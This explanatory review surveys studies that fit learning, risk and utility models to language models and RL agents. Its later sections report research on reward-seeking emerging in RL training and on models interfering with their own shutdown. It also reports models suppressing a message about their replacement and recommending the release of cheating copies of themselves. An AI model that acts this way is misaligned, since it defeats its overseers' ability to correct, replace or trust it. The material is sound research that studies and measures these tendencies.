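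*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), an early study of this kind, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five tasks. In one, eight machines came in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18; $21 and $24; $27 and $30; and $33 and $36. After 60 rounds, the language models had to choose between machines from different pairs. The $18 machine had been the better one in its pair and the $27 machine the worse one, so a player who had learned only relative values would wrongly prefer the $18 machine.

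A player who always chose the higher payout would pick the machine with the higher relative value 62.5% of the time. The language models picked it 72% of the time, and 93% of the time when the prompt also stated which machine had paid more in each round.

Hayes and colleagues fitted eight versions of the learning model and compared them by BIC. The versions differed in whether rewards had partly relative values, whether there were one or two learning rates, and whether choice consistency could change between the two phases. Versions with relative values had the best BIC more often in four of the five tasks. The comparison was informative because a version without relative values could reproduce some, but not all, of the bias.

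The fits also suggested a confirmation bias. With the ordinary prompt, the average learning rate was 0.48 for outcomes that supported the language model's choice and 0.17 for outcomes that contradicted it. If the chosen machine's estimate was 0.5, a payout of 1 would raise it to 0.74, but a payout of 0 would lower it only to about 0.42. The language models dated from early 2024, and the prompt told them not to explain their choices. Researchers have since found a separate kind of evidence, signals resembling prediction errors inside a Llama model.

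*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a different overall conclusion with newer models. It compared five language models with 360 people, 120 on each of three tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks offer large rewards but lose in the long run because of larger penalties, and the other two offer smaller rewards but do better overall. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees how many of ten boxes are red and how many blue, guesses which colour hides a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number under an unstated rule that changes without warning.

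All five language models beat people on the first task. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people on the second, and DeepSeek-R1 only matched them on the third, but the other models did at least as well as people on every task. The models often played differently from people. In the last ten rounds of the Iowa task, people chose the two good decks about equally often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew 88% of its cards from the good deck with rarer penalties and o4-mini drew 80% from the other good deck.

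For the Iowa task, Li and colleagues fitted a process in which every deck's value fades a little each round, and the latest outcome adds to the value of the chosen deck. The average parameters were as follows:

| Player | Share of past value kept each round | Choice consistency | Outcome sensitivity | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
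| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

Outcome sensitivity is an exponent applied to the size of each win or loss. Doubling a win raises its subjective value by 25% when the exponent is 0.32, the human average, and by 93% when it is 0.95. Loss aversion is a multiplier on the subjective value of losses, so a value of 2 makes a loss count twice as much as an equal gain.

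Li and colleagues call the first parameter the learning rate and report that it is higher in language models, but in their equation a higher value means slower forgetting. An outcome from ten rounds ago keeps about 3% of its weight at the average human value and about 80% at DeepSeek-R1's.

This explains an apparent conflict with *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which reports low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.22, when the options were equally rewarding. That study used the ordinary learning rule, in which each update keeps a share 1 − α of the old estimate, where α is the learning rate. Its language models therefore kept between 78% and 91% of the old estimate, so both studies found that the influence of past outcomes fades slowly. The fitted values for choice consistency were all at the upper limit, about 5. This indicates that the choices were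 very regular, but the values can't be used to rank the language models by consistency.

Some of Li and colleagues' other parameters are also hard to interpret. In the Cambridge task, the median risk aversion was 6.4 for people and 692 for Gemini. This hundredfold difference implies little difference in caution, because their equation uses the parameter inside a logarithm, and increasing it above a certain level has almost no further effect. With the starting score of 100, the difference in utility between losing the smallest bet and losing the largest is 2.92 for a parameter of 6.4 and 2.94 for 692. Gemini did bet cautiously, usually less than 30% of its score, but the bets are better evidence of that than the parameter.

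The bets also differ from people's in a way that is visible without fitting a model. People bet more when the odds were better, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% whatever the odds. Psychiatrists associate a failure to adjust bets with conditions such as addiction, but here it could come from a sound calculation, because always betting the maximum on the more likely colour gives the highest expected score in this task.

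Li and colleagues report that their estimates converged, meaning that repeated runs of the fitting algorithm agreed on the parameters. Runs can agree even when the model describes the choices badly, so researchers need a separate measure of fit.

### Attitudes to risk

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from expected value. In the version that researchers usually fit to language models, a gain of x has the value x^σ and a loss of x has the value −λx^σ, as in Li and colleagues' model of the Iowa task. λ is again loss aversion, and researchers read σ as an attitude to risk, with values below 1 indicating caution about gains. Suppose a coin toss wins $30 or loses $20. If σ and λ are both 1, the toss has a value of 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 5, and the player accepts. Raising λ to 2 lowers the value to −5, and the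 player refuses.

A third parameter, γ, controls how much weight each probability gets. At γ = 0.685, an estimate for people, a 10% chance counts as if it were about 17%.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether prospect theory describes language models at all before interpreting its parameters. The researchers gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and told the reasoning models not to calculate expected values. They called a fit reliable if its predicted choice probabilities were off by no more than 0.20 on average and it improved on random guessing by at least 0.10 on a standard index.

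Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both tests. Qwen2.5-14B had a loss aversion (λ) of 1.91, the closest of the seven models to the human figure of 2.63. A researcher who looked only at the parameters could have picked it as the most human, although the theory described its choices badly. The fitting procedure returns a λ for any set of choices, including those of a model that always picks the first option, so λ means little unless the theory also predicts the choices.

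Even a model that passes the test may choose irregularly. Qwen2.5-7B passed with a loss aversion of 0.01, which would mean that it gives losses almost no weight. This value is at the boundary of the range Wang and colleagues allowed, and they treat it as a sign of irregular choices.

They then replaced the numerical probabilities in the lotteries with words. To find the percentage that each language model treated as equal to a phrase such as "highly likely", they offered it the same prize with either a stated percentage or the phrase. They used each model's equivalents to rewrite the lotteries with approximately the same probabilities. For most models, σ changed little, but λ and γ changed considerably. The parameters of larger models changed less, but they still changed. If λ measured a stable attitude to losses, rewording the lotteries while preserving the probabilities should not have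 changed it.

Newer results support prospect theory more than earlier ones did, but they don't show human-like loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), versions of the theory fitted eight of nine language models better than their rivals did and predicted between 73% and 95% of choices. No rival fitted the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick, well. Loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the classic human estimate of 2.25.

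*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models with 360 people and checked the fits on held-out data. The language models fell into two groups. Those trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff, while conversational models were more sensitive to the order of the options and to whether the prompt described gains or losses. When the probabilities were stated, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was at least 0.96 for the leading reasoning models, but 0.55 for GPT-4.1, a conversational model.

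The format changed the parameters here too. When a list of 20 or 100 past payouts replaced the stated probabilities, σ rose from 0.93 to 1.57 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Taken literally, these values mean the model went from slightly risk-averse to risk-seeking, although the gambles were the same.

Ge and colleagues also fitted two versions of the theory to the same human choices. People's σ was 0.04 under the first version, which means extreme risk aversion, and 0.87 under the second, about the same as for most of the language models. Both versions fitted about equally well. The estimates probably differ because the first version includes both loss aversion (λ) and choice consistency (β). In a choice between two losses, only their product affects the prediction, so a λ of 2 with a β of 5 gives the same prediction as a λ of 1 with a β of 10. The second version avoids this problem by using one consistency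 parameter for gains and another for losses.

A nearly perfect fit can also leave σ uncertain. For gambles with stated probabilities, the correlation between predicted and actual choices was 1.00 for two reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. Their values of σ were 0.85 and 1.33, which would make the first risk-averse and the second risk-seeking. But the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and a wide range of σ can produce the same choices on so few pairs.

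Ge and colleagues describe their fitted model as "a descriptive summary rather than a definitive mechanism". They advise against treating its parameters as precise estimates and rely mainly on broad comparisons, such as the one between reasoning and conversational models, which gave the same result under both versions.

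## Preferences: utilities fitted to choices and predicted from training

Prospect theory starts from sums of money and uses a formula to turn them into values. Many outcomes a language model might choose between, such as a new library or a change in the law, have no number to put into such a formula. Researchers can still estimate a utility for each outcome by offering the model two at a time and recording which it picks. They can then test whether the utilities predict the model's choices in pairs they have not yet offered.

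### From pairwise choices to scores

In the simplest version, the gap between two utilities determines the chance of choosing one outcome over the other:

P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

This is Rasch's formula, with one outcome's utility in place of ability and the other's in place of difficulty. Here also, only the differences between utilities matter.

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a language model what a town should build. It chooses a library over a swimming pool 73% of the time, and the pool over a car park 73% of the time. Each percentage implies a utility gap of 1, so the utilities could be 2 for the library, 1 for the pool and 0 for the car park. The model should then choose the library over the car park 88% of the time, which the researcher can check.

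If the model instead chooses the car park over the library 73% of the time, its preferences form a cycle. The library's utility would have to be 1 higher than the pool's, the pool's 1 higher than the car park's, and the car park's 1 higher than the library's, which is impossible. The best-fitting utilities are equal, so the predicted rate is 50% for every pair. Someone who saw only the utilities would conclude that the model was indifferent, although it has a clear preference within each pair.

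Utilities can also fit badly when the choices contain no cycle. If the model chose the library over the car park only 55% of the time, the utilities would predict the right winner but overstate the strength of the preference. Researchers often report how many winners the utilities predict correctly, but that count would not show this error.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published an older version in 1927, in which the utilities themselves are noisy. An outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean, μ, with a standard deviation, s, and the respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment:

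P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. If the means differ by 1, the chance of choosing the better outcome is 84% when both variances (s²) are 0.5 and 69% when both are 2. Because each outcome has its own variance, a respondent can have a more settled view of some outcomes than of others. But the outcome with the higher mean is always chosen more than half the time, so Thurstone's version can't fit a cycle either.

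### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Each language model read two descriptions at a time and answered "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. There are 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative ones.

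The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always answers "A" then chooses each option 50% of the time and counts as indifferent, so its habit of choosing the first option isn't mistaken for a preference. Reverse-scored items correct for agreement bias in a similar way.

Larger models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these emerge with scale.

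A newer model gave similar results. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) collected 102,960 choices from GPT-5.1 between 144 teaching scenarios. The choices were transitive (free of cycles) in 99.78% of the sampled sets of three scenarios, and the utilities matched the direction of 92.79% of preferences. But he had written the scenarios in groups of three, with one following a teaching principle, one neutral and one contradicting it, so a model that simply recognised good teaching would avoid most cycles.

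Coherence therefore shows that a single ranking summarises the choices well, but not where the ranking comes from. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models were more alike, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data.

They also looked for structure that a ranking alone would not have. One test used lotteries. If a model gives $100 a utility of 2 and nothing a utility of 0, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. The gap between the lottery's utility and this average shrank as models grew, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the possible candidates, weighted by probability.

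Another test used 20 invented two-step situations, in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good ending. The larger the model, the more closely the value it gave each starting point matched how good its likely endings were. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the models' knowledge of what usually causes what seems to have contributed to the utilities.

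The most widely alarming results were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

utility = a ln(N) + b

"Utility Engineering" calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility to a model as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life.

Such a ratio can look more extreme than the choices behind it. If a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan, the exchange rate is e^(0.46/0.2), or about 10. But in the logistic version, a gap of 0.46 means the model chooses the Japanese life over the American one only 61% of the time. The ratio is large because a is small, meaning the model barely responds to the number of people saved. If a were 1, the same gap in b would give an exchange rate of 1.6. Interpreting an exchange rate therefore requires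 both a and the choice probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' activations. They trained linear probes on the activations recorded while a model processed a single outcome, to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. As model size increased, the probes came to predict choices nearly as accurately as utilities fitted directly to those choices. A linear probe can therefore recover information about the ranking before the model compares two outcomes. However, the model may not use this information when it chooses, and the probes could be detecting something that only correlates with utility, such as how pleasant a description sounds.

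Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities predicted answers in a different format, although the model still had to make a choice.

### Utilities that do not act as incentives

People usually choose an outcome they prefer when it is on a list, and work harder when their work can bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

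They first fitted Thurstone's model to each language model's choices in four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

The language models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt for each task described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes, producing 8,400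 comparisons.

A null result would mean little if the models could not vary their effort or the judges could not detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons on the same tasks. The win rates leave out ties:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a special effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
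| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The instruction to make an effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a high-utility outcome did so in none. The instruction also made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, while replacing a low-utility outcome with a high-utility one added fewer than two words.

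Zhou and Ackerman rule out several other explanations. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, so the lack of effect was probably not due to the outcomes being too similar. Allowing the models to reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were also not already doing their best, because the effort instruction easily improved on their ordinary work, and their work for high-utility outcomes was no better than ordinary. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people had no detectable effect.

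The interval does not rule out an advantage of three or four percentage points, and the study did not include the most capable models of the time. The harmful outcomes also complicate the conclusion, because they show that a promised consequence can affect the quality of the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may reflect that training rather than a general tendency to work for preferred outcomes.

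Other evidence suggests that the utilities play a larger role in behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The open questions about paintings fit this pattern. Utilities seem to predict what models choose or recommend, but not how well they perform a task.

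In this literature, a "preference" is a tendency to select one outcome over another when the prompt asks for a choice. It need not be a desire that motivates the model in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman infer that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This eases the worry that a model might secretly work harder for some causes than for others, but a skewed ranking could still directly affect a model's decisions about which patients to treat first or which charities to recommend.

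### Predicting preferences from training

All of these utilities describe a model that has already been trained. A developer would also like to know beforehand which preferences training will produce. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, tries to predict this for agents much simpler than language models. The agents learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

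Each agent was a neural network with 4.8 million parameters that saw an 8-by-8 maze as an image and moved one square at a time. It received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in sequence, and some mazes contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. There were 298 agents across all combinations.

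Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The 24 objects combined four colours with six shapes, including some shapes that no agent had met in training. Each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs. Nothing in the training determined what an agent should do when, say, a blue cross and a red ring were both present, so it might have wandered at random.

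The choices were fairly coherent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players, which has the logistic form above. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the direction of 89.73% of preferences in the remaining pairs.

The scores also showed that when the agents generalised, shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. For example, an agent whose goal changed from a blue diamond to a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

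Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training changes them. An object's value, v, depends on the numbers for its features. In a maze with objects A and B,

P(reaching A) = e^v_A / (e^v_A + e^v_B + 1)

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The simulation uses the same goals in the same order as the real training. At each of 100 small steps per stage, it changes the ten numbers in the direction that most increases

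P(reaching the goal) + τ × entropy

The entropy is highest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or miss it, so this term keeps the values from growing without limit. In a maze without a distractor, the values stop changing when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Each stage starts with the values from the end of the previous one.

How much each feature changes depends on its salience, or how readily the agents learn to value it. Suppose, to simplify, that the salience is 2 for crosses and 1 for both red and diamonds, that all values start at zero, and that learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1.5. Each stage then makes up the difference between the goal's current value and 1.5, and divides it between the goal's two features in proportion to their salience:

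| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.75 when it first meets the red cross. Only 0.75 remains to be learned, of which 0.25 goes to red and 0.50 to the cross. The cross therefore ends up with half the value it would have had if the agent had trained only on the red cross. The diamond keeps its value from the first stage.

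The simulation also predicts that the order of training affects which object the agent reaches. If green has a value of zero, an agent with the third row's training should reach a green diamond 44% of the time and a green cross 35% of the time when both are in the maze. With the order of training reversed, it should reach the diamond 31% of the time and the cross 51% of the time.

This resembles blocking, an effect in animal learning in which an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which inspired Brown and Young, explains blocking by a prediction error, as in the slot-machine learner's rule.

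Their full method also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. In the fit, training on diamonds raised the value of circles, which no agent had trained on, and training on crosses lowered the value of rings. The method has 57 settings, which are the same for every agent and cover the salience of the features, these cross-effects, τ and the starting value. The researchers ran the simulation for all the agents and adjusted the settings until the predicted choices were as close as possible to the real ones.

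With settings fitted to all the data, latent policy gradients predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases when reaching neither object counted as a third outcome, and in 79.03% when only the two objects counted. The second figure is fairer to compare with the Elo scores' 89.73%, because the Elo test also compared only the two objects. Latent policy gradients are less accurate on this comparison, but they need only an agent's training history once the shared settings are known, whereas the Elo scores required 24 numbers for each agent, estimated from its own choices.

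The harder test was to predict the effects of kinds of training that the fit had not included. For this, the researchers report a loss, the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are exactly right:

| Settings fitted to | Predictions for | Loss | Loss if all outcomes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage training | Two-stage training | 0.1851 | 0.3776 |
| Training without distractors | Training with distractors | 0.1535 | 0.3656 |

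The method removed about half of the loss in the first case and 58% in the second. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse on two-stage agents, with a loss of 0.2644, so earlier training mattered. A version that left out the order of the stages had a loss of 0.2018, only slightly higher than the full method's. Order affects these agents' preferences, as the Elo scores had shown, but it explains little of the variation.

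Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated goals. The ten numbers are inferred from behaviour, so even though they predict it successfully, this does not show that the network stores ten such values.

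### The four assumptions in language models

The maze experiment belongs to developmental cognitive interpretability, which relies on four assumptions:

1. An AI system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure.
2. A few interpretable latent variables, such as values or goals, capture that structure.
3. Information about the training is enough to predict how these variables develop, without testing or examining the trained system.
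4. Researchers can learn the rules from similar systems and apply them to new kinds of training and new situations.

The maze agents provide some support for all four. In language models, the evidence for the first two is mixed. Utilities summarise choices well, especially in larger models. But language models can behave quite differently when a small detail of the prompt changes, and Zhou and Ackerman's results show that variables fitted to one kind of behaviour may not predict another. A latent variable that describes choices between outcomes is not yet a motive in the sense the programme needs.

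Nobody has directly demonstrated the third and fourth assumptions in language models. Developers can predict from the amount of data and computation how well a model will predict text, but that is far from predicting what it will value. In the preference-training experiment of Murthy and colleagues, the fitted weights moved as expected from the training data, but the choice of starting model seemed to matter more. A simulation of a language model's values would have to account for the starting model's earlier training, which involves far more than two goals. The programme's proponents have begun to apply latent policy gradients to simple forms of character training, in which developers train a language model to show particular traits.

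### Why some traits spread during training

Another approach to the same problem tracks how often a trait appears during training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to let developers find which pressure is responsible for an unwanted trait and change that pressure.

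Training selects for traits that appear in higher-reward attempts. Suppose a language model shows some trait in 20% of its attempts at a task, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9 while the others average 0.6. If training weights each kind of attempt by its average reward, the trait's share rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate study, analyses such changes with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. One term is the covariance between the trait and the reward, divided by the average reward. Here it is 0.048 / 0.66, which gives the rise of 7 percentage points. A second term covers changes in the trait that selection does not explain. The paper emphasises that a trait can spread through selection even if the reward does not target it. For example, if correct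 answers happen to sound more confident, rewarding correctness will also make the model sound more confident.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. A strategy that works in all ten of a model's training environments is reinforced throughout training, while a trick that works in only one is reinforced in a tenth of it. Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a reward instead of simply trying to do the task, is one such general strategy. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its accompanying toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough.

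It is less clear whether this happens in real training. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made one model more inclined to please its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

Traits in this sense are features of behaviour that researchers can count. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, instead proposes describing language models by their cognitive patterns, which he defines as computations inside the model that influence its actions. Training can also strengthen or weaken these computations. But several different computations might lead a model to give answers that please a grader, so if it gives more of them after training, we can't tell from that alone which computation has grown stronger.

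## Propensities: inferring why a model acts from changes to its situation

A capability is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. A language model may be able to write a convincing lie but hardly ever tell one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing a model's capabilities with a task's demands is not enough to predict the model's behaviour, particularly for agents and on safety questions.

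Evaluators usually measure a propensity by counting how often a behaviour occurs. The count does not explain why the model behaves that way, so it is a poor guide to what the model will do in other situations. Some researchers therefore change one feature of the situation at a time and infer why the model acts from how its behaviour changes.

### Too little and too much

In item response theory, more ability always raises the chance of success. More of a propensity can help or harm. An investor who is too cautious misses good bets, and one who is too reckless takes bad ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each question a band of suitable propensities, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

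P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity. One logistic term lowers the chance of success when θ is too low, and the other when θ is too high. The factor A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and an adjustment to the parameter a keeps the chance near 50% at each limit. For a band from −2 to 2 (with a = 1 before the adjustment), the chance is 100% at θ = 0, 54% at θ = 2 and 17% at θ = 3. Without an upper limit, the equation becomes the two-parameter model of ability.

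The width of the band depends on the question. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money but is biased towards red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight bias will make it fail, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias will.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push twelve language models to seven levels of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer without knowing. The estimated propensity correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or more in most cases. They also used ratings of what existing benchmark questions demand to predict which ones each model would answer correctly. On benchmarks left out of the fit, adding propensity ratings to capability ratings improved the predictions for ten of the twelve models. The average gain was only 0.019 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers expect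 propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings.

Romero and colleagues have since written rating scales for 28 propensities, such as cooperativeness and the need for power. One language model wrote test questions, each for an intended band of the scale, and another rated each question's band without seeing the intended one. Both limits of the band matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level for 83.2%. This agreement is evidence about the questions and does not measure any AI system. Some of the 28 propensities are also similar to each other. For example, psychologists distinguish a need for achievement from valuing achievement, but nobody has shown that the distinction holds for AI.

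### One rate, two explanations

We can estimate accurately what a model tends to do without knowing why it does it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives an example. Suppose a newly trained model interferes with its own shutdown much less often than older models do. It may have a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or it may be less willing to interfere with any process that people have set up. The difference matters because, in the second case, the model might still act to preserve itself if it faced a threat that did not look like a shutdown procedure.

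Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model interferes when this can change the outcome and when it can't. With invented rates, the comparison might come out as follows:

| Model | Interferes when this would prevent shutdown | Interferes when this could not prevent shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 4% |
| New model with less self-preservation | 4% | 4% |
| New model with less willingness to interfere | 4% | 0.7% |

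A tester who ran only the ordinary shutdown test would get 4% for both new models.

A high rate of bad behaviour is just as hard to interpret, because researchers often adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves. A model that resists shutdown in such a scenario may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or a sufficiently elaborate scenario might push it into almost anything. Removing only the threat of shutdown helps to separate these explanations.

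### Twelve features in eleven environments

Järviniemi and colleagues built eleven simulated work environments, several of them variants of the same scenario. Each gives a language model an opportunity to act against people's intentions. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a model reviews the work of copies of itself and can recommend releasing them even though they cheated.

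The researchers call such actions "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" would suggest that the model's values caused them. Some may be mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B recommended release in 7,107 of 7,118 reviews, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it in none of 313. This looks like a difference in propensity, but a model can also recommend release because it has misunderstood the task, in which case its capability would explain the recommendation.

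They varied twelve features of the situation:

| Strategic features | Non-strategic features |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Whether instructions discourage misaligned actions |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the model's | Whether instructions favour acting independently or consulting people |
| Whether the model faces replacement or another threat | How the instructions tell the model to reason |
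| Whether people will review its actions | How much irrelevant material the environment contains |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The label the model puts on its written reasoning |

The strategic features affect how much an unsanctioned action would help achieve a goal. They come from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with widely different goals would have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the features between the two columns is a judgement call.

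For every run, a computer chose each feature's value at random and independently of the others. If threats had always come with private reasoning, nobody could have separated the effects of the two. The study collected 628,653 runs from 23 language models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Another language model checked whether the model being tested took one specific action in each run.

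### Measuring effects in odds

The researchers fitted a logistic model to the results:

P(unsanctioned action) = σ(k + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The constant k sets the starting level for a given language model and environment. Each c is one feature's contribution, which depends on that feature's value in the run. The odds of the action are e raised to the sum in brackets, so a feature that adds 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds, whatever they were before.

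Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 33% to about 50%, and 96% to about 98%. The rise from 33% to 50% is by far the largest in percentage points, but only because the same change in odds moves a rate more near the middle of the scale. Changes that are equal in percentage points can also differ greatly in odds. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while going from 50% to 54% multiplies them by less than 1.2.

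In the shutdown example, being able to prevent shutdown multiplies the older model's odds of interference by six, from 1:24 to 1:4. It does the same for the new model that is less willing to interfere, from 1:144 to 1:24. These two models respond equally to the chance of survival and differ only in k. For the new model with less self-preservation, the odds do not change.

To check how much their simplified equation misses, Järviniemi and colleagues repeated some combinations of features 30 times and estimated how much of the variation in behaviour any model could predict. On average, a version of the equation with extra features for each environment explained roughly half of that predictable variation. The twelve features alone often explained much less.

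### What changed the behaviour

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. In 92% of the cases where goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect, they made unsanctioned actions more likely. This consistency across models and environments suggests a general tendency.

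To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much each improved the fit. For example, the strategic features alone might raise ln(L), the logarithm of the likelihood, by 60, the non-strategic features alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. The strategic features would then add 60 if they entered the model first and 50 if they entered last. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement would be 55%.

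The actual share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 language models with enough data. It showed no clear trend across four groups of models sorted by capability. Strategic features therefore help to predict behaviour, but "half" is hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. The share depends on which features they chose and how prominent they made them. Goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs, while the signs that an action would fail were subtler.

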